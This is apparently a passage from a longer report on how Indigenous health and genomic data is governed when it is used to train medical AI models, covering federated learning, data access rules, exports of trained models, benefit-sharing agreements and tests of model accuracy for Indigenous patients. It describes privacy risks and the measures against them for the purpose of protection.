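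The reopening took longer than planned. On 22 October, Collins announced that an independent security firm had confirmed the platform met its security requirements. In mid-November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control health data. *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), the University of Manchester's notice for a meeting on 16 December, describes a staged reopening.

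The cost of checking is less of an obstacle for a small collection. More than 22,000 researchers have used UK Biobank, so 80 staff would be one for every 275. A nation that admits five teams a year could probably manage with one part-time reviewer and a statistician to consult.

### Federated learning

Federated learning keeps the records at each site and sends the model to them. One training round has four steps:

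1. A coordinator sends the current parameters to every site.
2. Each site trains the model on its own records.
3. Each site sends back its changed parameters.
4. The coordinator averages them, giving more weight to sites with more records, and starts the next round.

Suppose the model has one parameter, *w*, that starts at 1. Nation A's clinic trains on 300 records and returns 1.2, and Nation B's clinic trains on 100 records and returns 0.8. The new value is the average weighted by number of records, (300 × 1.2 + 100 × 0.8) ÷ 400, or 1.1. Both clinics' records affected the model, though neither clinic saw the other's.

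However, the changes to the model can reveal a patient's record. Suppose the model predicts severity as *w* × measurement + *b*, with *w* starting at 1 and *b* at 0. A site trains on one patient, whose measurement is 2 and true severity is 3. The model predicts 2, so the error is 1. Training changes *b* by 0.1 × error, which is 0.1, and *w* by 0.1 × measurement × error, which is 0.2.

The coordinator receives only these two changes but can use them to work out the whole record, even though the record never left the clinic. Dividing 0.2 by 0.1 gives the patient's measurement, 2. Dividing 0.1 by 0.1 gives the error, 1, and adding that to the model's prediction of 2 gives the true severity, 3.

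This calculation fails when a site averages the changes over many patients, so the agreement should set a minimum number of patients for each update. Encryption can also let the coordinator see only the sum of all the sites' changes. Adding random noise hides individuals further but makes the model less accurate, especially at small sites. The local server's log will show what code ran and what the site sent, but not whether an update reveals patient data.

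In federated learning, the nation's control depends on who runs the local server. If the nation runs it, the arrangement satisfies OCAP's principle of possession for the records, and the nation can leave before the next round. If a city hospital runs it, the hospital holds the records and decides whether to leave. Either way, the coordinator normally gets the finished model.

### The IBVL's access rules

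The IBVL has much stricter rules than UK Biobank. The Silent Genomes Project requires anyone who wants access to register and state their profession, institution and planned use of the library, and staff approve or decline each request. At every visit, users agree again that the library is for diagnosis, and they must give a reason for each variant they look up.

The library shows users how common a variant is. Nobody can see an individual's data, even on request, and the library releases regional frequencies only case by case. Users may open up to 100 variant pages in 24 hours and must ask permission to open more. They may not store multiple frequencies, try to identify anyone, or use the library commercially.

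The cap makes bulk training impractical. One person viewing 100 pages a day would need 10,000 days, or about 27 years, to collect a million frequencies. If 100 people each used their full allowance for the same developer, they could finish in 100 days, so the project also needs to check who registers.

A breach should show in the audit trail, which records who looked up what and when. The project monitors the trail for unusual patterns and immediately suspends accounts that show them. The project can also report misuse to the person's employer, professional body or community, and the provincial health authority can take legal action. A clinician who copies a few frequencies into a notebook would probably go unnoticed, but would not have enough data to train a model.

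Researchers apply to the SG-IBVL Governance Committee, and the data stays on the project's own systems even if the committee approves. The committee's first criterion is whether the work would benefit Indigenous people's health. The two proposals and one manuscript it reviewed in 2025 all met this criterion. A developer could apply to test a diagnostic model against the library, but couldn't train a model to predict disease on variant frequencies alone, because they aren't linked to patients or diagnoses.

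The SG-IBVL Governance Committee's *Terms of Reference* (2025) provide for 8 to 12 members. They include an Elder or Knowledge Carrier from the territory around the hospital that hosts the library; First Nations, Métis and Inuit members; Indigenous scholars; and people connected to the communities in the heart study that supplied the samples. Members must step aside when they have a conflict of interest. The committee aims for consensus and otherwise decides by majority, but it had not set voting procedures when it adopted the terms.

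The committee's authority is limited. A hospital research institute in Vancouver holds the data, and the provincial health authority is legally responsible for the institute. If the library closed, the committee would give "strategic guidance" on what happened to the data, which is weaker than a right to decide. A First Nation that reads OCAP strictly could reasonably object that it doesn't possess the data. Moving the library to a server that First Nations run would be expensive, and a written right to take the data back might be a good substitute.

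### Why controlling files does not control parameters

A developer can follow every rule about files and still leave with what the model learned from them. Suppose a company trains a model inside a secure environment and asks to export its parameters. A reviewer can spot a row in a table of results that describes one person, but can't find such information by reading the parameters, which are a long list of numbers.

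A trained model's parameters may still contain records. A table with 1,000 entries for each of 500,000 people has 500 million entries, and a model with 7 billion parameters has 14 parameters for each entry. The model therefore has plenty of room to memorise people's records, though this doesn't prove that it has. UK Biobank's oversight committee sees a "reasonable prospect" that users could prompt a model trained on its data to reproduce participants' records.

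Secure environments have different rules for trained models. Under Genomics England's *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models*, researchers can bring in a model, train it and export acceptable outputs, but can't export a model they trained inside. UK LLC (2025), which runs a research environment for British population studies, also lets researchers bring models in but currently doesn't let them take models out. Under HIC's *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE*, reviewers estimate the risk that a model contains individual records, because they can't look for definite proof as they would in a table. They prefer to learn about a planned model at the start of the project.

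UK Biobank is more permissive. Under its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, researchers must return a model's parameters, which UK Biobank can offer to other approved researchers. Researchers may also share the trained model with third parties, unless it could be used to retrieve participants' records, generate equivalent real or synthetic records, or otherwise substitute for access to the data. They may not put participants' data into a publicly available generative model.

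The main weakness of UK Biobank's policy is that the researcher decides whether the model could reproduce records, and a researcher who wants to publish has a reason to underestimate that risk. The test also covers only privacy. The policy would allow the release of a model that can't reproduce records but might still estimate ancestry or predict schizophrenia in a named nation. An Indigenous authority needs to consider what a model can do as well as whether it can reproduce records.

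### What contract terms on the model can add

A ban on exporting models is the safest rule, but it also stops a useful diabetes model from reaching clinics. If a nation wants the model used outside, the contract has to govern the parameters directly. The consent form already limits the model's purposes, and these terms would help enforce the limits:

- **Parties.** The nation signs the contract itself. If only the hospital and the company sign, the nation may be unable to enforce it.
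- **Copies.** The company keeps a register of every copy of the parameters, including backups and fine-tuned versions, and gives it to the nation every six months.
- **Testing.** Someone other than the company tests whether the model reveals its training records before any copy leaves the secure environment.
- **Audit.** An auditor visits on a fixed date each year, at the company's expense.
- **Breach.** The company reports a suspected breach within 24 hours, stops using the model while the nation investigates, and pays an agreed sum if it broke the terms.

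To test the model, the auditor could take 500 records from the training set and 500 similar records that were not used in training. A program then uses the model's confidence on each record to guess which set it came from. If the program is right about 500 times out of 1,000, it is doing no better than chance. If it is right 700 times, the model has retained traces of individuals and should stay where the data is kept. A result near chance doesn't prove the model is safe, because somebody may devise a better attack later.

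A nation could adapt UK Biobank's rule on returning parameters so that the company returns them to the nation's own authority, which would decide whether anyone else could have them. The nation could then test the model without relying on the company.

If an employee leaks a model's parameters, the nation may have a claim against the company under their contract, but the contract doesn't bind a stranger who downloads them. UK Biobank also shows that a right to audit does little if nobody uses it. If leaking a model could cause serious harm, its parameters should stay in the secure environment and only its predictions should leave.

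### Synthetic data and the blockchain proposal

Developers sometimes propose synthetic data as a way around these restrictions. They train a generator on the real records to produce artificial patients with similar patterns. One kind of generator learns to compress each record into a few numbers and rebuild it, then creates new patients from new numbers. Others could train models on the artificial records without seeing the real ones.

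A model that generates synthetic patient records is trained on the nation's data, so it needs the same permission as any other model. It may copy unusual patients closely, and patients are more likely to stand out in a small community. Synthetic records also do not protect the community as a group, because a good generator reproduces its disease rates, and a researcher can still publish a damaging finding from them.

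Synthetic data is more useful under the community's own controls. The developers of the Aboriginal perinatal model used it to enlarge a training set of fewer than 300 mothers and tested the model only on real records. Their paper, *The world's oldest living culture leads the way with interpretable generative AI*, adds that synthetic data doesn't replace real-world diversity or outside validation. A nation could also give developers a deliberately crude synthetic table to test their code on before they apply for access.

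The b-IDS blockchain of community decisions, described in *The Lancet Digital Health*, could be used with any of the arrangements above. Unlike the IBVL's audit trail, it would let a nation hold its own copy of the record and notice if the hospital changed an entry. A secure environment could also check the record automatically and block any training run without a current approval.

But a blockchain would store a false statement that a council had approved a project just as it would a true one. The sellers on Xianyu would have looked like authorised users in its records because they used colleagues' accounts.

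### The objection that separate stores weaken models and slow science

Small, separate stores can miss variants that pooled data would reveal. Suppose a harmless variant appears on one in every 1,000 chromosomes in a population. The IBVL's 596 people carry 1,192 copies of each non-sex chromosome, so the chance of missing the variant is 0.999^1,192, or about 30%. If ten libraries of this size pooled their data for the same population, the chance would be close to zero. Models that learn from individual genomes also benefit from larger datasets, and no single Indigenous nation has enough people to train a large model from scratch.

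Access rules also slow research. When UK Biobank closed its platform, researchers complained of missed thesis deadlines and project milestones at risk. Imaging researchers had already objected to the platform because it lacked the tools they needed. A developer who needs agreements with 20 nations could easily spend more time negotiating than training a model.

Libraries can combine results without combining records. Ten libraries could each report how many copies of a variant they found and how many chromosomes they checked, and adding up the counts would give the same frequency as pooling the genomes. Federated learning does something similar for models, though less exactly. A developer can also bring a model pre-trained on other data into a nation's secure environment and fine-tune it there, which takes far fewer local records than training from scratch. These methods would not satisfy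 a company that wants to publish one general model trained on everyone's data.

Keeping data in one central store can also slow research. UK Biobank closed its platform because of exports that it traced to a few accounts, and had to email 28,582 researchers to tell them. If the data had been in 20 separately run stores, 19 might have stayed open.

Rocher and Morley argue that researchers who lose people's trust also lose data. England abandoned Care.data, a planned central database of general practice records, in 2016, after 1.5 million people opted out of having their data used beyond their own care. Rocher and Morley expect the communities with the strongest historical reasons for distrust to be the most likely to withdraw. Their argument is about individuals opting out, but it applies at least as well to a nation that can refuse on behalf of all its members. A developer may then have to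 choose between restricted access to a nation's data and no access.

There is also a scientific reason to keep some data local. The developers of the Aboriginal perinatal model note that small datasets may reflect communities that differ from one another, and a pooled model can average those differences away. This loss is plausible for a mental health questionnaire but less so for a chest scan, because a broken rib looks much the same in every community.

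In expert comments on the UK Biobank breach published by the Science Media Centre, one contributor accepts that research always involves some risk to participants in exchange for new knowledge, and wants patients to be free to decide whether to accept that trade-off. For Indigenous data, the nation must also be able to make that decision. It may accept a weaker model so that its records stay within the nation, and a developer who disagrees with that choice can offer better terms.

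## Agreeing what the community receives

The developer and the community also need to agree on what the community gets in return for its data. WHO's *Guidance for human genome data collection, access, use and sharing* (2024) lists shared profits, fair access to diagnostics and treatments, technology transfer and training as benefits, but adds that what counts as a benefit is subjective and depends on context. So the developer has to ask what the community wants. Both sides should know how long each benefit will take to arrive.

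| Benefit | When it usually arrives | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Control over later uses | At signing | Nobody checks what the company does |
| A fixed fee | At signing, or when collection ends | It looks small if the product succeeds |
| Jobs and training | During the project | They end with the funding |
| Better diagnosis | When a tool reaches clinics, often years later | It helps only people who are ill |
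| Free use of the model | When the model works and a local clinic can run it | The clinic lacks staff, or the company stops updating the model |
| Royalties (a share of sales) | After sales begin | The product never sells |
| Equity (a share of ownership) | When someone buys the company or it lists its shares | The company fails first |

Research can also improve care without producing anything to sell. Medical Brief reports that doctors in French Polynesia had reason to widen access to a gout drug after a company's study found that local people did not have the raised risk of a fatal reaction seen in some Asian populations.

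### What a variant library does for a sick child

When doctors sequence the genome of a child with an undiagnosed disease, a background variant library lets them set aside common variants, which are unlikely to cause a severe rare disease. Most reference data comes from people of European descent, so a harmless variant that is common among First Nations people can look rare and suspicious.

The IBVL covers 1,192 copies of most genes, so a variant on 2% of copies should appear about 24 times (1,192 × 0.02), and usually between 14 and 34 times. About 4% of people carry at least one copy of such a variant. If one copy were enough to cause a severe disease, all of them would have it, so the doctor can rule out that one copy is enough.

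Some diseases occur only when a person has two faulty copies of a gene. If a variant has a frequency of 2%, about 1 person in 2,500 has two copies of it (0.02 × 0.02). Cystic fibrosis is about that common in people of northern European descent, and its variants have a combined frequency of about 2%. Before setting a 2% variant aside, the doctor should therefore check whether the child has two copies of it, or another suspicious variant in the same gene. The Silent Genomes Project says only that a more common variant is "less likely" to cause a rare disease.

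A variant that never appears in the library is probably rarer than about 0.25%. If its true frequency were 0.25%, the chance of missing it in 1,192 copies would be 0.9975^1,192, or about 5%. A rare variant isn't necessarily harmful, since everyone carries some rare harmless ones. The estimate also applies only to the populations in the library, and a variant missing from it may be common in the child's own nation.

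Suppose sequencing leaves 40 suspicious variants in a First Nations child. The library shows that 25 of them are common. The doctor checks whether any of these could cause disease when a child inherits two copies, then sets aside 22, leaving the laboratory 18 variants to investigate instead of 40. If one of the 18 causes the disease, the child may get the right treatment sooner, and relatives can find out whether they carry the variant.

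Nobody has yet reported how many extra diagnoses the IBVL produces. Before the library existed, the Silent Genomes Project sequenced the genomes of 100 Indigenous families. According to Illumina's *Bridging the diagnosis gap for Canada's Indigenous children* (2023), about a quarter of the patients received a clear diagnosis, and about half of the variant information returned to their doctors was uncertain. Illumina makes sequencing machines and helped fund the study. The uncertain results are a good reason to build a library, but the way to test its benefit is to re-analyse the undiagnosed families' genomes with it and count the new diagnoses.

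The benefit also goes mainly to people with genetic diseases and their relatives, so most of the 596 donors may never use it. The project began in 2018 and still had no library in July 2023. A nation that wants something for all its members, or wants it soon, will need to negotiate other benefits as well.

### What international rules require

The Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 treaty under the Convention on Biological Diversity, requires states to take measures so that people who use genetic resources share the benefits fairly, on terms both sides accept. It doesn't cover human DNA. Paragraph 5 of the decision that adopted the protocol, the Convention's *Access to genetic resources and the fair and equitable sharing of benefits*, states that human genetic resources "are not included within the framework of the Protocol", though the parties kept the option of reconsidering this later.

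The Nagoya Protocol covers traditional knowledge associated with plants, animals and microbes. A company that trains a model on a nation's plant remedies may have duties under national laws that implement the protocol, even though a company that trains on its members' genomes does not. The protocol's annex is also useful to negotiators because it lists benefits that developers rarely volunteer, such as a fee per sample and joint ownership of patents.

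The Cali Fund, which the Convention's parties set up for genetic sequence data, has the same gap. *Indigenous microorganisms and benefit sharing* (Riddle, Sterling and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fund's rate is 1% of a company's profits or 0.1% of its revenue, but that payment is voluntary.

WHO's principles cover human genomes, including those in old collections, but they are guidance, not law. WHO wants people and communities to benefit fairly when others use their genome data. It recommends that, before collecting anything, researchers consider how to share risks and benefits, including affordable access to any resulting products. It also wants consent to be specific about use by for-profit companies and about AI training. WHO doesn't set a percentage or say who should pay, so a company could follow the guidance and still offer very little.

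Ethics committees may not secure benefits for the community either. *A framework for the promotion of ethical benefit sharing in health research* (Bedeker, Nichols and colleagues, 2022) observed that benefit-sharing plans did not yet feature prominently in funding applications or ethics boards' requirements. The community's main protection for human data is therefore usually its contract.

### The San and hoodia

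The best-known agreement concerns hoodia, a succulent that the San of southern Africa have long eaten to suppress hunger. South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR) patented the active ingredient and licensed it to Phytopharm, a British company, as a possible obesity drug. After legal negotiation, the CSIR acknowledged the San's contribution in 2002. The World Intellectual Property Organization's *Leveraging Economic Growth through Benefit Sharing* gives the terms of the March 2003 agreement. The San would receive 6% of the CSIR's royalties and 8% of its milestone payments, which a licensee makes when a project reaches an agreed stage.

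These percentages apply to the CSIR's income, not to sales. If Phytopharm paid the CSIR a royalty of 5%, sales of $100 million would bring the CSIR $5 million and the San $300,000, or 0.3% of sales. Public Eye's *The SAN CSIR ABS Agreement* estimates the San's share at 0.03% to 1.2% of net sales. It also criticises the agreement for barring the San from claiming co-ownership of the patents or contesting them.

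The drug never reached the market. Pfizer and Unilever both abandoned it, Unilever after its trials found adverse effects, and Phytopharm later dropped it. Roger Chennells, the San's lawyer, had expected them to receive 12 million rand within three or four years of the agreement. They had received about 500,000 rand ($73,000), according to *San people's cactus drug dropped by Phytopharm*.

Other agreements give communities larger shares. *Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander populations in genomic research* reports that the Kani of India receive half of the licence fees and royalties from a drug based on their knowledge of a fruit. If the licence royalty were 5% of sales, half of that royalty would be 2.5% of sales. A nation should therefore always check whether its share is a percentage of sales, royalties or something else.

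### Companies that pledge a share of revenue

Variant Bio, a company in Seattle, looks for drug targets in the genomes of populations with unusual health traits, including Māori. Its commitments have three main parts, set out in Variant Bio's *Benefit-Sharing Pledge* (2024):

- 10% of each study's budget, up to $100,000, goes to local organisations once the company has all the samples.
- 4% of net revenue goes to partner communities' organisations every year.
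- If someone buys the company or it lists its shares, communities receive the proceeds of 4% of its shares, and the annual payments end.

The company also promises its reasonable best efforts to make any resulting medicine affordable to the communities whose data led to it.

The first part has already paid for things people can use. Wits University's *Academic-industry partnership co-creates a new model for sharing the benefits* (2026) describes two studies that Variant Bio funded in South Africa. At the rural Agincourt site, the money bought 55 water tanks for 31 villages. A later phase gave 65 schools generators, projectors, printers and internet connections at a cost of about $73,000, as much as the San had received in total from hoodia.

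The second part depends on income, and Variant Bio first earned revenue in 2025. In April 2026 the company expected to distribute 4% of that revenue within a few months. The revenue follows a deal with the drugmaker Novo Nordisk worth up to $50 million. ASCP's *Variant Bio To Share Revenues With Indigenous Communities That Offered Genetic Data* (2025) reports that communities in nine countries or territories would share in it. They would receive at most $2 million, which is 4% of $50 million, but the pledge excludes money that pays for research. If $30 million of the deal were research funding, communities would share $800,000, or an average of about $89,000 for each country or territory.

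Other definitions in the pledge also limit which communities receive the long-term payments. A population qualifies only while the company can still use at least 80% of its samples. If 201 of 1,000 donors withdrew consent, the other 799 would lose their community's future payments too. This gives people a reason to press their neighbours not to withdraw, so a nation should refuse such a clause. Pilot projects, which can have up to 1,500 participants, don't qualify either, so a small nation should check that its agreement doesn't call the study a pilot.

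The definitions also fit drugs better than software. Net revenue includes payments for products and for access to findings from the samples. Variant Bio launched an AI drug-discovery platform in January 2026, according to its *Media & Press* page, but the definitions don't mention models. If one payment covers both findings and something else, the company's board decides how much of it counts as net revenue. An agreement for a medical model should explicitly count income from licences, subscriptions and fine-tuned versions as revenue, and let an outside accountant settle disputes.

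Variant Bio is still far ahead of the usual practice, in which communities get nothing.

### Building an institution instead

Indigenous scientists founded the Native BioData Consortium, a non-profit research centre and data repository, on the Cheyenne River Sioux Reservation in South Dakota in 2018. The Consortium says its work includes advising tribal leaders and preparing young people for careers in data, science and medicine (Native BioData Consortium, 2025). In a sponsored article in Tribal Business News, its founder, Joseph Yracheta, argues that tribes need their own institutions and expertise to set the terms of research and commercial partnerships.

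Institutions like this take years to build and may never lead to payments for community members. But they make later negotiations more equal, because a tribe with its own data scientists can check a company's claims about what the data is worth. A developer could offer something similar on a small scale by paying two members of the nation to work on the model and training them so they can test it after the company leaves.

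### A fee, a royalty and equity compared

The figures in this example are invented. A company wants a nation's retinal photographs to train a model that detects diabetic eye disease. It offers the nation a choice of a $200,000 fee at signing, a royalty of 2% of sales for ten years, or 2% of the company's shares, a stake that will fall to 1% when the company issues new shares to later investors. The nation proposes half the fee and half the royalty.

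| Outcome | Fee | Royalty | Equity | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model never sells and the company closes | $200,000 | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Sales total $15 million, and the company is sold for less than its investors put in | $200,000 | $300,000 | $0 | $250,000 |
| Sales total $200 million, and the company is sold for $300 million | $200,000 | $4 million | $3 million | $2.1 million |

Equity pays nothing in the middle case because investors usually have the right to recover their money before ordinary shareholders get any.

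If the chances of the three outcomes are 70%, 25% and 5%, the royalty would pay $275,000 on average, the mix $237,500, the fee $200,000 and equity $150,000. The royalty has the highest average, but there is a 70% chance that it pays nothing. An investor can spread that risk over 50 companies, whereas a nation may have only one such agreement. The mix is probably best for most nations because it guarantees a payment in exchange for a somewhat lower average.

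Equity might still be worth having if it came with a vote or a board seat, since the nation could then object to a sale to an insurer. Variant Bio's pledge gives communities money when the company is sold or listed, but no vote.

An agreement that grants the community a free licence needs a clause for the case in which the model never sells. Before closing, the company should have to give the nation's clinic a working copy and the documentation needed to run it. Somebody would still have to maintain the model and meet the rules for medical devices, so the copy may be worth little without a budget.

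### Why a small contribution is hard to price

The royalty example assumed that the model was the whole product and that 2% was a fair rate. Both assumptions are doubtful. A hospital may buy a $1 million software package in which the model is one of 12 tools, and the seller can claim that the model accounted for very little of the price.

A fair rate is even harder to set when the nation's data is a small part of the training set. Suppose Nation A's 420 genomes are among 100,000 in the general-purpose genomic model. The model earns $10 million a year, and the company sets aside 2%, or $200,000, for everyone who contributed data. If it divides the money in proportion to the number of genomes each contributed, Nation A gets 0.42% of it, or $840 a year, which is less than an audit of the payment would cost.

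Paying by the number of records also treats every genome as equally useful. The hundred-thousandth European genome adds almost nothing to a model, but Nation A's genomes may contain variants that appear nowhere else. The company could instead train the model with and without a group's data and pay the group based on the difference in accuracy.

Crediting each community with the accuracy lost when its data is removed fails when two communities' data overlap. Suppose a model is right for 70% of patients from two related nations when it is trained on neither nation's data, 78% with either nation's data alone and 80% with both. Removing either nation's data lowers accuracy by only 2 points, so the company would credit each nation with 2 points, even though their data together added 10.

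The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by averaging over the order in which the nations join. Each nation adds 8 points if it joins first and 2 if it joins second, so each gets credit for 5, and the credits add up to 10. With 20 contributors, an exact calculation would take more than a million training runs, one for each of the 2^20 combinations of data. Sampling the combinations gives an estimate with fewer runs, but the result still has to be converted into money. A hospital with no patients from either nation might pay nothing extra for those 10 points.

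Another approach is to estimate the cost of replacing the data. If recruiting and sequencing a person costs $2,000, then 420 new genomes would cost $840,000. This gives the nation a much better opening figure than $840 a year, but it is more a bargaining position than a measure of value, because nobody can replace a small nation's genomes by recruiting people outside it.

Surveys give some idea of what users would pay. Riddle and colleagues describe a survey in which researchers allocated an average of 2.5% of a hypothetical research budget to access genetic sequence data, which would be $50,000 for a project with a $2 million budget. Participants were willing to pay significantly more when the data came with clear records of its origin and of Indigenous consent.

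Variant Bio bases its 4% on the average royalty that American universities receive for early technology, rather than on any such calculation. In an explanation that the investor Alta Partners reposted, the company accepts that the data is difficult to value. This is a reasonable way to settle the question, but the company chose the comparison, and a nation could just as well point to the Kani's half.

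Riddle and colleagues recommend early talks and agreed terms that recognise cultural and environmental value as well as commercial value. For a model, the most workable terms are probably a minimum annual payment and a royalty rate that is fixed before training and doesn't depend on the nation's share of the records. A nation with very few records in a very large model may do better to forgo the royalty and ask for a fee, free use of the model and control over later uses.

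### Payment as undue pressure

Money may lead people in a poor community to agree to research they would otherwise refuse, or a council to approve a risky model. Because of this danger, the researchers in the South African studies recommend starting to discuss benefits before recruitment, so that nobody mistakes the benefits for an incentive to join.

Discussing benefits early helps, but it also means that everyone knows about them when they decide whether to take part. It matters more whether the benefits depend on that decision. Water tanks serve every household in a village, including those that gave no blood, so nobody loses water by refusing. But a payment that arrives only once the company has all its samples, as under Variant Bio's pledge, gives local leaders a reason to press people to volunteer. Paying on a fixed date, however many people volunteer, would remove most of this pressure.

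The objection can also harm the community if taken too far. The researchers, the company's staff and its investors all expect payment. A rule that only the community must contribute for nothing would keep it poor in order to protect it from temptation.

### Leaders who keep the benefits

Whoever receives money for a community may spend it on friends or on projects that only some members want. It may also be unclear which community should receive the money. *Benefit sharing in genomic and biobanking research in Uganda* (Mwaka, Bagenda and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem, based on interviews with 15 researchers and 19 ethics committee members.

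In the South African studies, researchers in Agincourt and Limpopo worked through long-standing community advisory boards and consulted traditional leaders, village representatives and education authorities. Soweto has no equivalent traditional leadership, so participants and ward-level groups took part, and local non-profit organisations had to meet published criteria. Wits University's *A blueprint for ethical benefit sharing* still lists competing priorities and gender equity among the difficulties.

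*Indigenous group to share royalties* reports that the San's money went into a trust for the "general upliftment, development and training" of the community, and that the trust had a government observer with no vote. Publishing a trust's accounts makes theft harder, although it doesn't determine whether a school or a clinic should come first. The developer shouldn't decide that, but it can publish how much it paid, when and to whom, so that members can ask their leaders where the money went.

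Members who live in cities are easy to overlook. A water tank or clinic on the reservation may do nothing for the people whose city hospital records trained the model. An agreement that relies on those records should put some of the benefit into urban services, such as free use of the model at an urban Indian clinic.

### Communities that refuse all commercial use

Some communities refuse commercial use at any price. The IBVL bars it altogether, and a nation may hold that nobody should profit from its members' genomes. A company that responds by doubling the royalty has misunderstood the refusal, and repeated offers become a form of pressure.

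Critics can argue that most medical tools reach patients through companies, so a ban on commercial use may mean that no tool reaches them. This is a real problem for a model that needs regulatory approval and years of maintenance, but less of one for a library of variant frequencies, which a public hospital can run.

The agreement needs to define "commercial" in either case. Illumina helped fund the Silent Genomes Project and sells the machines that Canadian clinics use for genetic diagnosis, so a ban on selling the data doesn't keep companies out entirely. The agreement should specify whether a public hospital may charge for a test that uses the model, whether a company may host the model for a fee, and whether a non-profit developer may later become for-profit.

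If the nation still says no, a company that intends to sell its model has to leave the data out. A university or public hospital could offer to build a separate non-commercial model, and the benefits to the nation would be better diagnosis, training and control over later uses. The nation can allow sales later, but it can't take back a model that a company has already sold.

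## Testing the model's accuracy for Indigenous patients and its portrayal of them

Free use of a model does little for an Indigenous nation if the model doesn't work for its members. Before release, a developer should test whether the model is as accurate for Indigenous patients as for other patients, and how it portrays them. Testing accuracy alone is not enough because a model can reach the right diagnosis and still add a remark about drinking that nothing in the patient's record supports.

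### Measuring accuracy for each group

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model works for a group that makes up 1% of patients, so the developer has to measure subgroup performance, the model's accuracy for one group alone. Suppose a model flags intensive-care patients who will probably go into shock, and a hospital tests it on 200 Indigenous patients and 1,000 others.

| | Indigenous patients | Other patients |
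|---|---|---|
| Went into shock | 40 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged | 28 | 85 |
| Did not go into shock | 160 | 900 |
| Of these, flagged | 24 | 90 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 70% for Indigenous patients and 85% for the others. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the condition whom it flags, here 15% for Indigenous patients and 10% for the others. The equalised-odds gap is usually the larger of the two differences between the groups, which is 15 points. Some researchers average the two differences instead, which would give 10 points, so a test report should state the method used.

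Positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, is 54% for Indigenous patients (28 of 52) and 49% for the others (85 of 175). A flag is slightly more reliable for an Indigenous patient, even though the model misses 30% of the Indigenous patients who go into shock and only 15% of the others. A developer who reported only positive predictive value would hide the higher miss rate among Indigenous patients, which is the more dangerous fault.

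Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes. If the model's predicted risks for the 200 Indigenous patients add up to 28 cases and 40 occur, it underestimates their risk. This matters most when a hospital uses the predicted risk itself to make decisions, such as who gets the last bed.

Many studies also report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A model can have a high AUROC and still be badly calibrated, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

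When one group falls ill more often than another, an imperfect model generally can't be well calibrated for both groups and have an equalised-odds gap of zero, so somebody has to decide which matters more. The nation may care most about missed cases for a cheap screening test, but more about false alarms for a treatment with serious side effects.

### Suicide-risk models at an Indian Health Service facility

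In *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024) tested two models on records from an Indian Health Service facility. One was from Vanderbilt University and the other from the Mental Health Research Network (MHRN), a group of American health systems. The researchers worked with the White Mountain Apache Tribe, whose Health Advisory Board and Tribal Council approved the study. Vanderbilt reported no Native patients in its validation sample, and they accounted for 1.1% of visits in MHRN's.

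The researchers expected both models to do worse at the new site. For each of 331,588 visits by 13,761 adults, 94% of them American Indian or Alaska Native, the models estimated the chance of a suicide attempt or death within 90 days. The researchers compared the models with the facility's existing screening, which combined questionnaires with any recorded suicidal thoughts or earlier attempts. The last column below shows how many flagged visits staff would have to assess to find one that was followed by an attempt, when each method catches about 35% of such visits.

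| Method | AUROC, attempts | AUROC, deaths | Visits to assess per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt model | 0.68 | 0.63 | 172 |
| MHRN model | 0.81 | 0.86 | 50 |
| Existing screening | 0.66 | 0.48 | 39 |

The MHRN model ranked patients well, and the Vanderbilt model barely beat the screening. Haroz and colleagues suspect that the predictors explain the difference. The Vanderbilt model used 713, many of which were counts of administrative codes that vary with how a clinic records its work. Body mass index was the third most important predictor at Vanderbilt and ranked 810th at the new site. The MHRN model used far fewer predictors, chosen from known risk factors such as depression and earlier attempts.

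Screening looks best in the last column, but its range of uncertainty overlaps with the MHRN model's. Screening also has no threshold that staff could lower to catch more people. The MHRN model could catch 70% of the visits that came before a suicide attempt, if staff assessed 123 visits for each one it caught. The figures for deaths are much less certain, because only 37 patients died by suicide.

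Both models were badly calibrated at first. The researchers corrected this with isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the rate of attempts among patients who had similar scores. A standard test then found no sign of poor calibration in either model. But this method keeps patients in nearly the same order, so it couldn't make the Vanderbilt model much better at distinguishing higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

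The same group then trained a model on the facility's own records. Its AUROC was 0.83, barely better than the outside MHRN model's 0.81, although the two studies defined the outcome slightly differently. *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification* (Goklish, Haroz and colleagues, 2026) compared the local model with a short suicide questionnaire across 26,896 emergency department visits. A suicide attempt or death followed 102 of the visits within 90 days. The questionnaire identified 17.8% of the 102, and the model identified 78.2% when it flagged roughly the quarter of visits with the highest predicted risk.

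At that threshold the positive predictive value was only 1.2%. The model flagged about 6,750 visits in two years, or nine a day, and about 80 of those flags were correct. That many false alarms may be acceptable if a flag leads to a short conversation, but not if it leads to involuntary hospitalisation. Goklish and colleagues would keep asking every patient the questions and use the model as a safety net, because a new patient has no history for it to use.

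Flagging a patient as at risk helps only if somebody acts on the flag. In *Designing a Clinical Decision Support Tool That Leverages Machine Learning*, Haroz, Grubin and colleagues (2021) asked nine Native American case managers and supervisors to help design both a tool for an earlier suicide-risk model and the care that would follow a flag.

### Tests in Alaska and Western Australia

The Alaska Tribal Health System, which Alaska Native people govern and run, plans a similar test. *Community-engaged artificial intelligence* (Rice, Rasmus and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that will run externally developed models for heart disease and cancer on the system's own data and check their accuracy, fairness and bias. If a model does badly, the team will either adapt it or make the case for training one inside the system. The paper reports no results.

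The health system is a good place for such a test because it has kept comprehensive records for decades and can account for every patient's final outcome. The team's first project concerns medical evacuation flights. Over 80% of Alaska's communities are not connected to a road system, so a model trained on data from a city would give little guidance on which patients need to be flown out.

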